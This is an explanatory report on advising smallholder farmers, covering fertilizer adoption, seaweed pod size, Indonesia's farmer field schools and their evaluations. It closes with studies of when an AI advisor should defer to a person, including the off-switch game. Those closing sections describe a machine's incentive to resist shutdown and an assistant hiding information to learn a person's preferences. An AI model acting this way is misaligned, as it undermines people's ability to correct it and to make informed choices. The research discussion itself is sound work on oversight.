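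Later research supports Suri on this point. Suri and Udry (2022), in *Agricultural Technology in Africa*, describe "pervasive heterogeneity" in what farmers gain from new technology across the continent. In lecture slides, Suri (2024) attributes this variation to differences in soil and weather, and adds that government recommendations are often wrong about soil.

Free delivery may have increased fertilizer use because it helped farmers who procrastinate, or because it helped farmers who choose sensibly, as Suri thinks, but live far from a shop. But distance can't explain why delivery worked after the harvest and had no effect a few months later. Procrastination probably matters in Busia, where the typical farmer lives about half an hour's walk from a market, and distance probably matters more in the remote places Suri describes. An advisor can find out which problem a farmer has by asking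 how far away the shop is and when she last had cash.

### When experts test on unusual plots

Experts can also measure the right thing under the wrong conditions. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions*, examined trials with 336 farmers in Siaya, also in western Kenya. Agronomists had put together what they considered the best fertilizer packages for maize and soybean. Villagers nominated half the farmers for being good at their work, a common way to recruit for such trials, and the researchers chose the other half at random. The researchers then estimated how the packages would have performed with the soil and care that ordinary plots get.

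For every shilling spent on inputs, the soybean package seemed to produce 12.5 shillings' worth of extra crop. After the adjustments it produced 0.6. The maize package hardly moved, going from 3.9 to 4.2. (None of these figures counts labour.)

Part of the reported soybean gain came from how the agronomists calculated yields. They scaled up the harvest to make up for missing plants, which were a third of the soybean crop, and left out plots that failed completely, so the reported yields were higher than what farmers harvested. The trial plots were also weeded better than the same farmers' other fields. With maize, though, more plants survived on the fertilized plots, so correcting for missing plants hid part of the benefit.

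A typical farmer would therefore have been right to reject the soybean package and wrong to reject the maize package, although the same agronomists recommended both on the same kind of evidence. Discounting all expert trial results by a fixed amount would not have distinguished the two packages. Agronomists often require a package to return twice its cost, and the soybean package easily passed that test. An AI advisor that learns from published trials will pick up the same errors unless it considers who ran each plot and how they handled failures.

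### Seaweed in Nusa Penida

Busia's farmers knew that fertilizer was profitable, but the seaweed farmers studied in *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) had missed something important about their own crop. Farmers in Nusa Penida, a district of Bali, drive stakes into the shallow seabed, stretch lines between them, and tie on cuttings from the last harvest, known as pods. A crop takes 35 to 40 days. The farmers had been doing this for 18 years on average, so many had probably brought in more than a hundred harvests.

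The researchers asked 489 farmers about their methods. Nearly all could give the distance between their lines and the best distance between pods. But 86 percent couldn't say how big their pods were, and 87 percent wouldn't guess the best size.

Then 117 of them took part in a trial on their own plots. Of these, 65 cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted the pods into small, medium and large and put each size on separate lines. The other 52 planted pods of set weights, covering a wider range of sizes, either 15 or 20 centimetres apart.

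The farmers chose spacing well but size poorly. The best spacing was 15 centimetres for 80 percent of them, and most already used it. In the first group, the median farmer could have earned 7 percent more by always planting the best of the sizes he already used instead of his average size, and 23 percent more by moving from his worst size to his best. In the second group, moving from the usual average size to the best size tested would have raised earnings by an estimated 38 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 59 percent.

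These are projections from the trial harvests, and they assume that seaweed prices stay the same and farmers change nothing else. Nobody measured the farmers' incomes afterwards, but pod size clearly affected the harvest.

No single pod size was best for every farmer. In the sorted group, the largest pods did best for about half the farmers and the smallest for about 30 percent. An expert who recommended one size to everyone would have misled many of them. An outsider could help by suggesting that size might matter and offering a way to check it on each plot.

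The farmers had helped to plant, weigh and record everything in the trial, but they changed little in the next crop. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of results from his own plot, pointed out the best pod size, and talked it through with him. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to a comparison group, and their pods were about 7 grams heavier, on a base of roughly 100 grams.

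The 7-gram result is statistically borderline. It also came from the group with sorted pods, while the group with more to gain showed no clear change in size. And because the table came with a recommendation, some farmers may have just followed advice. That is less likely to be the full explanation, given their earlier answers. About 10 percent had said they would change methods because the government or an NGO recommended it, while about 40 percent had said they would after seeing results from other plots.

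### How experience can fail to teach

Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' mistake with a model in which attention takes effort. A harvest depends on many choices, and the farmer starts with a belief about how likely each one is to matter. She tracks a choice only if she expects the gain to outweigh the effort.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tracking pod size long enough to learn its effect would cost a farmer $5 worth of effort. She thinks there is a 2 percent chance that size matters, and that if it does, getting it right would be worth $100. Her expected gain is $2, less than the $5 cost, so she reasonably ignores pod size.

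The model assumes that she then cuts pods to random sizes and doesn't remember which went where. At harvest she sees that some lines did well and others badly, but she can't connect this with size. Nothing has contradicted her belief, so she ignores size again the next season. If size does matter, she keeps losing $100 to save $5, and another ten years of farming won't correct the mistake. The loss could be any amount, since it depends on how much size matters, not on how much attention costs.

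Her carelessness also produces a fairly good experiment, because she plants many different sizes in the same water. She lacks only a record of the results, so the model predicts that a summary of them can teach her something when another season of the same work would not.

A farmer is more likely to overlook an important choice when the work is complicated. Suppose each choice matters with probability *p*, and she recognises an important choice with probability *q*. Her chance of overlooking at least one important choice among *N* choices is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))^*N*. If a fifth of choices matter and she recognises nine in ten of those, this chance is 33 percent for 20 choices and 64 percent for 50.

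An advisor can partly guess what a seaweed farmer will miss, because the spacing of pods is still visible at harvest but their original size is not. Earlier experience can also mislead farmers, since on land the distance between seeds often affects the harvest but seed size usually doesn't. Hanna and colleagues also retell a story about farmers in northern India who put blankets over their tractors' hoods in cold weather, which can overheat the engine. The farmers may have been treating tractors like the bullocks they used before.

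### Can they say what they do?

In the model, experienced people make mistakes only on details they don't pay attention to, and they can't say what they do on those details. This suggests that an advisor that disagrees with someone's habit should ask what they currently do on the exact point in dispute, such as how large the pods are or how much fertilizer goes in each hole. If they can't say, their habit is weak evidence of what is best.

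Suppose an advisor is 70 percent confident that large pods suit a plot better than small ones, but the farmer plants small ones. If she has kept track of pod size, and farmers who do so find the better option four times out of five, her choice should lower the advisor's confidence in large pods to about 37 percent. If she cuts pods without paying attention to size, she is equally likely to plant small ones whichever size is better, so the advisor should stay at 70 percent.

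Variation is a second clue, and the advisor can measure it without asking any questions. In Nusa Penida, pod sizes varied two to three times as much, relative to their average, as the distances between pods or lines. An AI advisor might see the same pattern in a few photographs of pods beside a coin.

The same test applies to experts. The ministry could say exactly how much maize its package produced, but an advisor that repeats the recommendation should be able to say how much the farmer would earn from following it on land like hers. If it can't, it has little ground for insisting.

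### Where the test fails

Tacit skill is the obvious exception. A farmer who can't say what her pods weigh may still cut them to nearly the same size every time by feel, and her habit could be excellent. To check, the advisor should ask her to cut a few pods and see whether they match, or ask her to show it one that is too small. In Nusa Penida, the weights of the average farmer's pods had a range of about 39 grams, a third of their average weight, which doesn't suggest this kind of skill.

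Inherited custom is harder to judge. About half the seaweed farmers had learned from their parents, and a farmer who copies a good method may know much less about it than the person who worked it out. She might measure fertilizer with her mother's old tin without knowing how much it holds. The tin's size reflects whatever her mother learned, so the advisor should find out how much it holds before dismissing the habit. If she can't explain why she does something, the advisor should also be careful not to treat her silence as ignorance. In Lansing's simulation of Bali, subaks that merely copied their most successful neighbours arrived at a good planting calendar.

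People can also pass the test and be wrong. A farmer who has always planted at exactly 15 centimetres can state the distance but may never have seen what happens at 25, which the trial didn't test either. The advisor needs to ask whether she has ever done it differently, and how that went. In Busia, farmers who used no fertilizer had noticed it and thought well of it, and they could have described their practice accurately. The advisor would not have learned from that description that they were short of cash at top-dressing time.

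The evidence behind the test is also thin. It comes from one crop in one district, and the trial compared one choice that farmers attended to with one they didn't. Pod size might have been hard to get right for another reason, such as the best size varying from plot to plot. Hanna and colleagues suggest asking factory managers and teachers similar questions before an expert advises them, which would show whether "I don't know" predicts mistakes in other kinds of work.

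Even when the test works as intended, it only shows that the advisor should put little weight on the habit. The advisor's own recommendation could still be wrong, as a standard recommendation on pod size would have been for many farmers. When neither the advisor nor the farmer knows the answer, the seaweed farmer can sort one batch of pods by size, plant them on separate lines, and find out in about 40 days. A maize farmer has to wait a season, and one dry year could give her the wrong answer.

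## What do farmer field schools do, and do they work?

A farmer field school is a season-long course built around tests of this kind. Farmers meet in a field every week, compare two ways of growing the same crop, and decide what to do next. A facilitator runs the meetings but tries not to tell the farmers what to conclude. *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* (Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues, 2014) reports that at least 10 million farmers in 90 countries had attended one by 2014. The schools seem to have helped farmers in small projects, but the evidence from national programmes is much less encouraging.

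### How insecticide created a pest

The first schools opened in Indonesia in 1989, a few years after the brown planthopper had threatened the country's rice supply. This insect, which also ruined the first high-yielding variety in Bali, is about three millimetres long and sucks sap from the rice plant. Farmers hardly noticed it before the Green Revolution. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015) explains how insecticide changed that. In an unsprayed paddy, a small bug eats many of the planthopper's eggs, and spiders eat the young that hatch. Insecticide kills the bug and the spiders, but the eggs survive inside the leaf sheaths, so the next generation hatches in a field with few predators.

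A female lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a generation takes 22 days. Suppose she lays 300 and predators leave one male and one female alive. The population then stays level. If spraying kills some of the spiders that eat them and 30 survive, half of them female, the population grows fifteenfold each generation and more than 3,000-fold in 66 days. These survival rates are invented, but they show why losing a few spiders can matter so much.

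The Indonesian government paid for much of the spraying. By the mid-1980s it was spending over $150 million a year on pesticide subsidies, and farmers who bought seed on credit had to take pesticides with it. Under official guidelines, they were supposed to spray on set dates, whether or not they had pests. According to *Reducing pesticide risks to farming communities*, a paper on field schools in Mali, researchers had known for some time that overusing insecticide set off planthopper outbreaks. So the policy was partly a failure to use what other experts knew. Many farmers probably did not know that spraying could cause outbreaks, since *obat*, an Indonesian word for pesticide, also means medicine.

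In 1985 and 1986 planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice. Local officials played down the damage to avoid embarrassing their superiors. By one popular account, President Suharto learned how bad the damage was only because farmers from his home village complained to his brother. In late 1986 Suharto banned 57 pesticide products, began to phase out pesticide subsidies, and made integrated pest management national policy. This approach relies on predators and other natural controls where possible and uses insecticide only when they fail.

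The agriculture ministry first tried to teach it by ordinary instruction. It gave its staff a six-day course and sent them out with leaflets and flip charts. They spent the entire budget, about $4 million, in seven months and reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers they were meant to train. Fewer than a quarter of those farmers entered a rice field during the training, and farmers said afterwards they had learned little they could use. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Indonesia's planning agency then tried something different.

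### A season in the field

A school usually has about 25 farmers, who meet once a week while the crop grows, about twelve weeks for rice. Their training field is divided into two plots. In Indonesia, they often sprayed one plot according to the ministry's guidelines and managed the other as they decided at each meeting. *Integrated Pest Management for Sustainable Intensification of Agriculture in Asia and Africa* reports that the course opens and closes with a "ballot box" test to measure what the farmers have learned.

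Each meeting begins in the field, where farmers in groups of five walk diagonally across the plots and stop at a random sample of rice plants. They look for insects, spiders, weeds, disease and damage, note the weather, the water and how far the crop has grown, and collect interesting creatures in plastic bags. Then they go to a nearby house or shed, where each group draws the rice plant at its present stage on a large sheet of newsprint, with the pests and predators they found on it. Because the group has to agree on one drawing, its members are likely to discover where their observations differ. The whole school then discusses the drawings and decides whether the plot needs anything that week.

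If a farmer asks what an insect is, the facilitator is supposed to reply "*Apa ini?*" ("What is this?"). The programme's staff regarded a direct answer as a lost chance to learn. The farmers can find out whether the insect is a pest or a predator by shutting it in a muslin net over a rice plant with other insects and seeing what it eats.

Farmers learn the names of insects slowly this way, but they get practice in noticing things and connecting them with results. The seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida had helped with every step of a trial but changed little until somebody showed them what their own plots had produced. Field-school farmers, by contrast, go over their results every week.

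The staff also stopped teaching the "economic threshold", a standard pest management rule, because Indonesian farmers found the calculation confusing. The rule tells a farmer to spray when the crop she expects to lose is worth more than the spraying would cost. If pests will probably eat 40 kilograms of rice worth 20 cents a kilogram, she stands to lose $8 and should not spend $12 on insecticide. The staff replaced this with an "experience threshold", a judgement that each farmer builds up by watching the field and considering her own circumstances. It is easier to use and takes account of predators, but an outsider can't easily check whether her judgement is right.

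Farmers also ran their own experiments. In 1990 another pest, the white stemborer, broke out in Indramayu, a major rice district in West Java. The ministry wanted to spray from the air. The programme's staff persuaded it to wait, and hundreds of villagers and schoolchildren picked the eggs off the rice by hand. This worked but took a lot of time, so groups of farmers looked for a better method with help from one of the programme's field coordinators.

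The farmers sprayed captured moths and found that they still laid eggs before they died. When they sprayed the eggs, healthy larvae hatched a week later. They found live larvae in the stubble of the previous crop, but burning or flooding the stubble killed few. The coordinator then explained that the insects lie dormant in bad conditions, and helped the farmers set up light traps to find out when the moths emerged. The farmers also made rain gauges from old water bottles, and discovered that the moths flew in large numbers after the first heavy rain of the season. A moth that finds no young rice within a week dies without laying eggs, so the farmers persuaded surrounding villages to sow their seedbeds after the main flight. Stemborer incidence fell below 5 percent, compared with 25 percent in neighbouring areas.

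The neighbouring areas may have differed in other ways, but this is a large gap, and the farmers had a plausible explanation for it. They worked out the solution with the coordinator, who knew about dormancy and light traps. The farmers could take measurements across the district and persuade their neighbours to sow late. An advisor that had only interviewed the farmers in 1990 would not have learned when to sow, because nobody there knew yet.

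### What the expert still controls

The facilitator lets the farmers decide what to do with their plot, but experts have usually already chosen which crop the school will study, what the farmers will compare, and roughly what they should count. Neither side has to accept the other's opinion about the facts, because both can look at the plots.

Sometimes the plots show that the experts were wrong. *Farmer field schools* (Waddington and White, 2014) describes a Nicaraguan project in which eight organisations ran schools that compared a plot using integrated pest management with a conventional one. The plot using integrated pest management yielded less in four of the eight and made less profit in six. Farmers in the project did not change how much pesticide they used. They may well have drawn the right conclusion, though an evaluator who measured success by adoption of the new method would call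 this a failure. Five other organisations in the project had no conventional plot, so their farmers lacked this evidence.

One pair of plots is a weak experiment because one plot may have better soil. Schools would learn more by pooling their results.

Whoever controls the design also chooses what to study. Some farmers in Kenya worried most about water and selling their crops, and their schools covered neither. FAO's guidelines call for farmers to help choose the topics, and Waddington and White found that farmers considered the courses more relevant when they did. An advisor could make the same mistake by running an excellent trial to answer a question the farmer doesn't need answered.

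### What the evaluations found

Early reports from Indonesia were very positive. Thorburn writes that farmers who attended cut their spraying from 2.8 times a season to less than once, and had slightly higher yields than other farmers. But the organisers had sought participants who could read and write and would turn up every week, and such people might have done better anyway.

Most evaluations do little about this problem. Waddington and colleagues found 92 that compared participants with other farmers, and judged only 15 rigorous enough to guide policy. Even those had a moderate risk of bias. Their last search, in October 2012, found no completed evaluation that had assigned schools at random, although they considered random assignment feasible. The table gives their averages for the more rigorous studies, relative to similar farmers without a school.

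| Outcome | Average difference, % | 95% confidence interval, % | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' pesticide use | −17 | −34 to +4 | 9 |
| Participants' yields | +13 | +4 to +22 | 11 |
| Participants' profits | +19 | +11 to +27 | 2 |
| Neighbours' pesticide use | −5 | −36 to +39 | 5 |
| Neighbours' yields | +2 | −3 to +8 | 4 |

The yield gain is based on the most studies, but it may be too high, because small studies with disappointing yields seem to have gone unreported. The profit figure comes from only two studies, with 488 farmers in total. The pesticide figure is uncertain because its interval includes zero. Another estimate in the same review, based on eight studies, is a 23 percent reduction, with an interval that excludes zero. Whether the schools clearly reduced pesticide use on average therefore seems to depend on which studies are counted. The reductions were largest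 and most consistent among cotton growers in Asia.

In *Sending Farmers Back to School*, Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2003) tested the Indonesian programme after it had expanded across the country. They used surveys of 320 rice-growing households in Java, taken in 1991, before any of their villages had a school, and again in 1999. By then 112 households had attended a school, 156 had not attended but lived in a village where others had, and 52 lived in villages that still had no school. They compared how much each group had changed, so that they would not mistake existing differences in harvests for an effect of the schools.

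Yields fell everywhere over those years, by 11 percent among graduates, 7 percent among their neighbours and 15 percent in villages without a school. Inflation-adjusted spending on pesticides rose by 81, 118 and 169 percent in the same three groups. After allowing for when each school had opened and for other differences between households and villages, the economists found no evidence that attending had raised yields or reduced pesticide use, although the raw figures look mildly favourable to the schools. They estimated that even before attending, graduates had been doing better than other farmers on yields and increasing their pesticide use more slowly, so anyone who simply compared the two groups would have wrongly attributed both differences to the schools.

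The study's own weakness is that its comparison group came from only five villages. *Does sending farmers back to school have an impact?* reanalysed the Indonesian survey data, separating recent graduates from earlier ones, and found that rice yields did rise soon after training, but the gain faded. Neither analysis found a significant change in farming practices. Vietnam's was the only other national programme with a rigorous evaluation by 2014, and researchers found no lasting benefit there either.

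Benefits sometimes grow over time. Tea growers in Kenya had no higher yields than a comparison group soon after their field schools, but two years later their yields had grown by 15 percent more than the comparison group's. Tea bushes live for decades, so better care may take longer to raise yields than it does with rice.

### Why the schools got worse as they spread

The early programme gave 2,300 pest observers 15 months of training each as facilitators. In the 1990s the World Bank lent money for a national programme, and the agriculture ministry took over. Its officials had spent years delivering instructions and meeting targets, and they ran the schools in much the same way. Thorburn reports that some schools existed only on paper. Feder and colleagues add that many farmers missed sessions at the others, and that money sometimes arrived late, so the lessons did not match what was happening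 in the rice.

Other countries had similar trouble. Waddington and White reviewed project documents and found that only a quarter of the projects reported having a plot farmed in the usual way. Some projects in Ethiopia and China used lectures, and in Cambodia and Uganda the facilitators ran the experiments themselves.

Supporters of field schools can fairly say that evaluators of such programmes were not testing real field schools. But a government deciding whether to fund 10,000 of them needs to know what it will get, and it probably can't find 10,000 people who are good at asking questions and willing to withhold the answers. An AI advisor might ease this shortage, but it would have to withhold answers it could give immediately, and it couldn't easily tell whether the farmers had walked the field or made up their counts.

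Farmers may also have had too little reason to change. Pesticides made up less than a tenth of a rice grower's costs in a normal year, so even a large cut in their use saved little money. The damage to health and wildlife was more serious, but much of it fell on other people.

The national programme ended in 1999, and two years later the government deregulated the pesticide trade. Companies offered farmers free T-shirts and lottery prizes, and held one-day "Farmer Field Schools" to promote their products. Since 2009 planthoppers have again destroyed large areas of rice in Java, and Thorburn thought in 2015 that the losses approached or exceeded those of the 1980s. He blames the return to heavy spraying, but admits that Indonesian data on pests are poor.

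It is hard to say how much the schools had done to keep the planthopper away in the meantime. Suharto's ban came three years before the first school and applied to everyone, while only about 2 percent of Indonesia's 44 million rice farmers and farm workers ever attended a school. The ban overrode farmers who wanted to keep using the banned products. Forcing them to stop is easier to defend than the orders in Bali, because each farmer who sprayed helped breed pests for the whole district.

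### Why the neighbours seldom learned

The planners meant to train only some farmers and expected them to teach their neighbours, which would have made the schools much cheaper per farmer reached. The table shows little sign that this happened. A survey in the Philippines likewise found that farmers who lived near graduates scored no better on a test of pest management than farmers who didn't.

A neighbour can see that a graduate is not spraying, but he can't see the spiders she counted before deciding that it was safe. If she told him not to spray, he might regret it a week later because his own field had fewer spiders. In India, some neighbours had heard about the new methods from graduates but lacked the confidence to try them. Cotton growers in China and Pakistan picked up the simple idea of spraying less from graduates nearby, but much of the effect wore off. Mali may be an exception,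 because records of pesticide purchases suggest that cotton farmers who had not attended also cut back.

The lack of spread could harm the graduates too. Feder and colleagues point out that pests from untrained neighbours' land can reinfest a graduate's field, and she may then go back to spraying. Farmers on the Balinese terraces had the same problem, since none of them could control pests alone. This is a reason to train most of one village before starting on the next, and Waddington and White recommend expanding the schools gradually in this way.

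### Who was left out

The people who attended were somewhat better off than those who didn't. In Feder and colleagues' survey, graduates owned an average of 1.24 hectares, compared with 0.71 for their neighbours. Across the studies Waddington and White reviewed, 41 percent of participants belonged to a farming association, compared with 13 percent of their neighbours. Some programmes chose educated farmers, hoping they would learn faster and teach others.

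Even when organisers wanted to reach poorer farmers, the way participants were selected often made it harder for those farmers to join. In Kenya, one village chose its participants at a meeting where no household headed by a woman was represented. Elsewhere, women could not attend the schools because they had no land, no time away from children, or no permission from their husbands. A programme in Zimbabwe first let villagers choose who would attend, and they favoured their relatives and friends. Staff then took over the selection from the villagers and reached mostly poor farmers.

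An advisor that learned about a village from the people at its field school would hear mainly from those with more land and better connections. A family that can't spare anyone for a weekly meeting may face different problems, such as a shortage of labour at weeding time.

### Would it be cheaper just to tell them?

Most field schools cost $20 to $40 per farmer, but a few expensive programmes raise the average to $56. Feder and colleagues put the cost in Indonesia at about $49. None of these figures seems to include the farmers' own time, about a dozen mornings in a busy season. For potato growers in Bolivia, a field school cost $76 per farmer, a community workshop $26 and a radio message less than $1.

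Cost matters less if the school pays for itself. Waddington and White cite estimates that each dollar spent on schools for cotton growers returned $2.73 in Pakistan, $1.29 in India and only 42 cents in China, where farms are small and training was expensive. These results depend heavily on how many farmers keep using what they learned. In India, the benefits covered the cost within a year if 90 percent of participants adopted the methods. If only 30 percent did, they had to keep using the methods for at least three years to cover the cost.

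Feder and colleagues conclude that the schools tried to teach too much. They suggest cutting the course to its most important topics and using mass media for simple messages, such as how to handle pesticides safely. That would save money and make the programme less dependent on gifted facilitators. The lessons might also spread better, because people can pass on a simple rule in conversation.

The failure of earlier instruction is weak evidence for field schools, though it is the usual argument for them. The government had told farmers to spray by the calendar, and its six-day course on not doing so taught them little, but both were bad instruction and don't show that good instruction would fail. A comparison in Vietnam is better evidence. A publicity campaign there had urged rice farmers not to spray early in the season, which is about as simple as pest advice can be. Rejesus and colleagues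 found in 2009 that farmers who attended a field school used significantly less pesticide, while those reached only by the campaign did not. This is a single study, and it leaves open whether the difference was worth the extra money.

Results from Bangladesh suggest that a one-day demonstration is better value than a field school for teaching a simple practice, such as picking pests off vegetables. Officers' visits were also better value than the schools for teaching grafting, even though it is much harder to learn. The technique changes little from one field to the next, so an officer can demonstrate it and correct a farmer's mistakes. But whether to spray depends on what is living in a particular field that week, so farmers can't get the answer from a leaflet and have to check the field themselves. A school may be worth its cost if it teaches them what to look for.

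## When is it best for the advisor to leave the decision to the person?

A farmer who has learned to check her own field has some of the facts that determine whether spraying or planting will pay. A more capable advisor has others, such as a good weather forecast, and either she or the advisor has to make the final choice. Computer scientists and economists have studied this problem with small mathematical games, which leave out most of what happens on a farm but let them calculate when leaving the decision to the person gives a better result.

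### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to her, an amount that may be negative and that only she knows. Switching off is worth 0.

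In a made-up example, an AI system can order seed on a farmer's account. It estimates that an order has a 60 percent chance of gaining her $40 and a 40 percent chance of losing her $30. If it orders without asking, she gains $12 on average. If it asks, and she always knows whether an order is good, she approves the good orders and blocks the bad ones, so her average gain is $24. Asking adds $12 to her average gain because it removes the 40 percent chance of losing $30.

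In general, the gain from asking is the smaller of two numbers:

P(*U* > 0) × (average *U* when it is positive) and P(*U* < 0) × (average loss when *U* is negative).

In the seed example these are $24 and $12. Neither number can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting for a rational person. It gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It doesn't need a separate rule requiring obedience, because her answer is evidence about what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would have no advantage.

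The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. When the robot is 99 percent confident that the seed order is a good one, asking is worth only 30 cents, and a busy farmer might prefer not to be interrupted. Designers can't fix this by making the robot unsure about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with no idea what the farmer wants also has no idea what to propose, and in their simulations this did more harm when the robot had more options to choose from.

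They assume that the person knows everything that matters. They add in a footnote that even a robot that knew the person's aims perfectly would need an off switch, because she might know a key fact that it doesn't. They do not consider the case where the robot also knows a fact that she doesn't, which is usual for a more capable advisor.

### When each side knows half of what matters

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap. Its main example is about deleting computer files. The person knows which version of an operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The payoffs also suit a farm, so this report uses a farm example with the same numbers.

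The farmer knows whether her field is clay or sand. The advisor knows whether the forecast is for light or heavy rain. All four combinations are equally likely. Clay holds water, so the crop does well in light rain and drowns in heavy rain. Sand drains quickly, so the crop needs heavy rain. Not planting always pays 0, and planting pays as follows:

| | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clay | +3 | −5 |
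| Sand | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the advisor also controls the planting machine, so it can plant without asking. The next table shows what the farmer ends up with under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Clay, light | Clay, heavy | Sand, light | Sand, heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor decides alone | +3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Farmer always decides | 0 | 0 | −1 | +5 | 1 |
| Advisor plants in light rain, farmer decides in heavy rain | +3 | 0 | −1 | +5 | 1.75 |
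| They pool what they know | +3 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 2 |

An advisor acting alone plants when the forecast is for light rain, because the payoffs of +3 on clay and −1 on sand average +1. When the forecast is for heavy rain, the payoffs of −5 on clay and +5 on sand average zero, so it gains nothing on average by planting. A farmer acting alone plants on sand, where the average is +2, and leaves clay empty, where it is −1. She does better than the advisor on average, but she misses the good harvest on clay in light rain because she doesn't know the forecast.

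The third arrangement does better because the advisor defers only where her knowledge of the soil matters most. Planting on the wrong soil lowers the payoff by 1 in light rain and by 5 in heavy rain. So the best advisor that can't talk to her sometimes acts without deferring to her, even though she is perfectly rational and both of them want the same thing, which never happens in the original off-switch game.

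The result is better still if one of them shares information with the other. The advisor can tell her the forecast and let her decide, or she can tell the advisor what the soil is like and let it decide. Either way the average is 2. Garber and colleagues prove this in general: if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss. An advisor that can explain what it knows should therefore do so before considering whether to defer, because if it defers without explaining, its knowledge goes unused.

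It is best for the advisor to leave the decision to the person when the advisor's knowledge is easier to share than the person's. The mathematics doesn't favour sharing in either direction, but practical considerations usually do. For example, an advisor can text a farmer a forecast, but the farmer may not be able to put into words how one corner of her field behaves after rain, so she will often be the one who can combine the two.

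### Redundant knowledge

The theorem behind this depends on whether one side's observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the state of the world once the other side's observations are known. The advisor can always leave the decision to the person if its own observations are redundant, and it never needs to if the person's are redundant.

The farmer or the advisor can decide alone if they already have the information the other would contribute. The farmer might have heard the advisor's forecast on the radio, or the advisor might have soil data from a sensor. Whoever decides doesn't have to know everything. A pest outbreak might surprise both of them, but it wouldn't change who should choose, because neither had any information about it.

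Redundant knowledge is easy to confuse with inaccurate knowledge. A farmer's guess about the rain might be right less often than the forecast and still improve it, if she makes different mistakes. However well she judges soil, her judgment adds nothing if a sensor already reports what she would have said. An advisor therefore can't show that her knowledge is redundant just by showing that it is more capable than she is. It has to show that nothing she could tell it, about her aims as well as her field, would improve the choice.

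An advisor can check whether each question is worth asking by working out what it would recommend after each answer the person might give. If it would recommend planting in both clay and sand, it doesn't need to ask which soil the person has.

### Why informing the person can mean deferring to her less

Garber and colleagues found that an advisor should not always defer more to a better-informed person. Their example uses three versions of an operating system, which can again be replaced with soils. Loam is a mixed soil that does well in either kind of rain, and all six combinations of soil and rain are equally likely.

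| | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clay | +1 | −5 |
| Sand | −2 | +3 |
| Loam | +3 | +3 |

At first, the farmer can recognise loam but can't tell clay from sand. An advisor that can't share the forecast with her does best by leaving every decision to her. She plants only on loam, and the average payoff is 1.

Then she digs a pit and learns to tell clay from sand. Now the advisor does best to leave the decision to her when heavy rain is coming and to plant without asking when light rain is coming. The average rises to 1⅓, although she makes fewer decisions.

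This is because she still doesn't know the forecast. If the advisor asked her every time, she would plant on sand, because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2, and she would refuse on clay. Those choices are right in heavy rain but wrong in light rain. When light rain is coming, planting on all three soils brings a total of +2, compared with +1 if the advisor leaves the choice to her.

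In some games, the advisor also defers less when it becomes *less* informed. So the share of decisions that an advisor leaves to people is a poor measure of how well it serves them. A regulator that ranked farm advisors by that share would rank this one lower just as its results improved. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples, and they may be rare. In this example, the puzzle disappears if the advisor can tell her the forecast. She then makes every decision, and the average is 1⅔.

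Limited communication can also give a well-meaning advisor a reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant may withhold information from a person to find out what she prefers. Suppose an app shows a farmer the yields of several kinds of bean and she always picks the highest, so her choices don't show which taste she likes. If the app hid the yields, her choice would reveal her taste, but she might end up with a poor crop. The app would no longer have this reason to hide the yields if she could tell it what she likes.

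### When asking costs something

Garber and colleagues assume that asking has no downside, that the advisor and the person interact only once, to make one decision, that the person reasons perfectly, and that both want the same outcome. Farm advice often violates all four assumptions.

The time it takes to ask is the easiest factor to add back in. In the four-payoff example, learning what the soil is like raises the average payoff from 0 to 2.5 when heavy rain is coming, but only from 1 to 1.5 when light rain is coming. If a conversation takes time worth 1 to the farmer, the advisor should talk to her before heavy rain but plant without asking before light rain, when the answer is worth only 0.5.

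When an app only gives advice, the main drawback of asking the farmer a question is that it tries her patience. The app can't plant without her, so it can't spare her the decision, but it can choose which questions are worth asking.

### When the person makes mistakes

Asking can also lead to a worse decision if the person gives the wrong answer. In the seed example, suppose the farmer approves bad orders and blocks good ones a fixed share of the time. Asking her is still better than ordering without her if she is wrong less than one time in three. If the advisor were 95 percent sure that the order was good, she would have to be wrong less than about one time in 26. So a farmer who is well worth asking may no longer be worth asking when the advisor is more certain. Whether this weakens the case for deferring as AI improves depends on what the added certainty is based on.

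Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler kind of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*,

where *r* measures how strongly her chance of approving rises with the true value of the action, and *c* is the chance that she reverses the robot's choice. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her answers track what is good for her. The second is what her reversals would cost if they were random. Their extreme case is a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler's answers track very little, so it shouldn't offer an off switch.

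*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's aims from the many orders she gives it. Each option has features, such as yield, price and days to harvest. Her aims are a set of weights on those features, and an option's value is the weighted sum. She usually orders the best option, but sometimes orders a worse one by mistake. The robot estimates her weights from her past orders and chooses the option with the highest value under that estimate, even if she has just ordered a different one.

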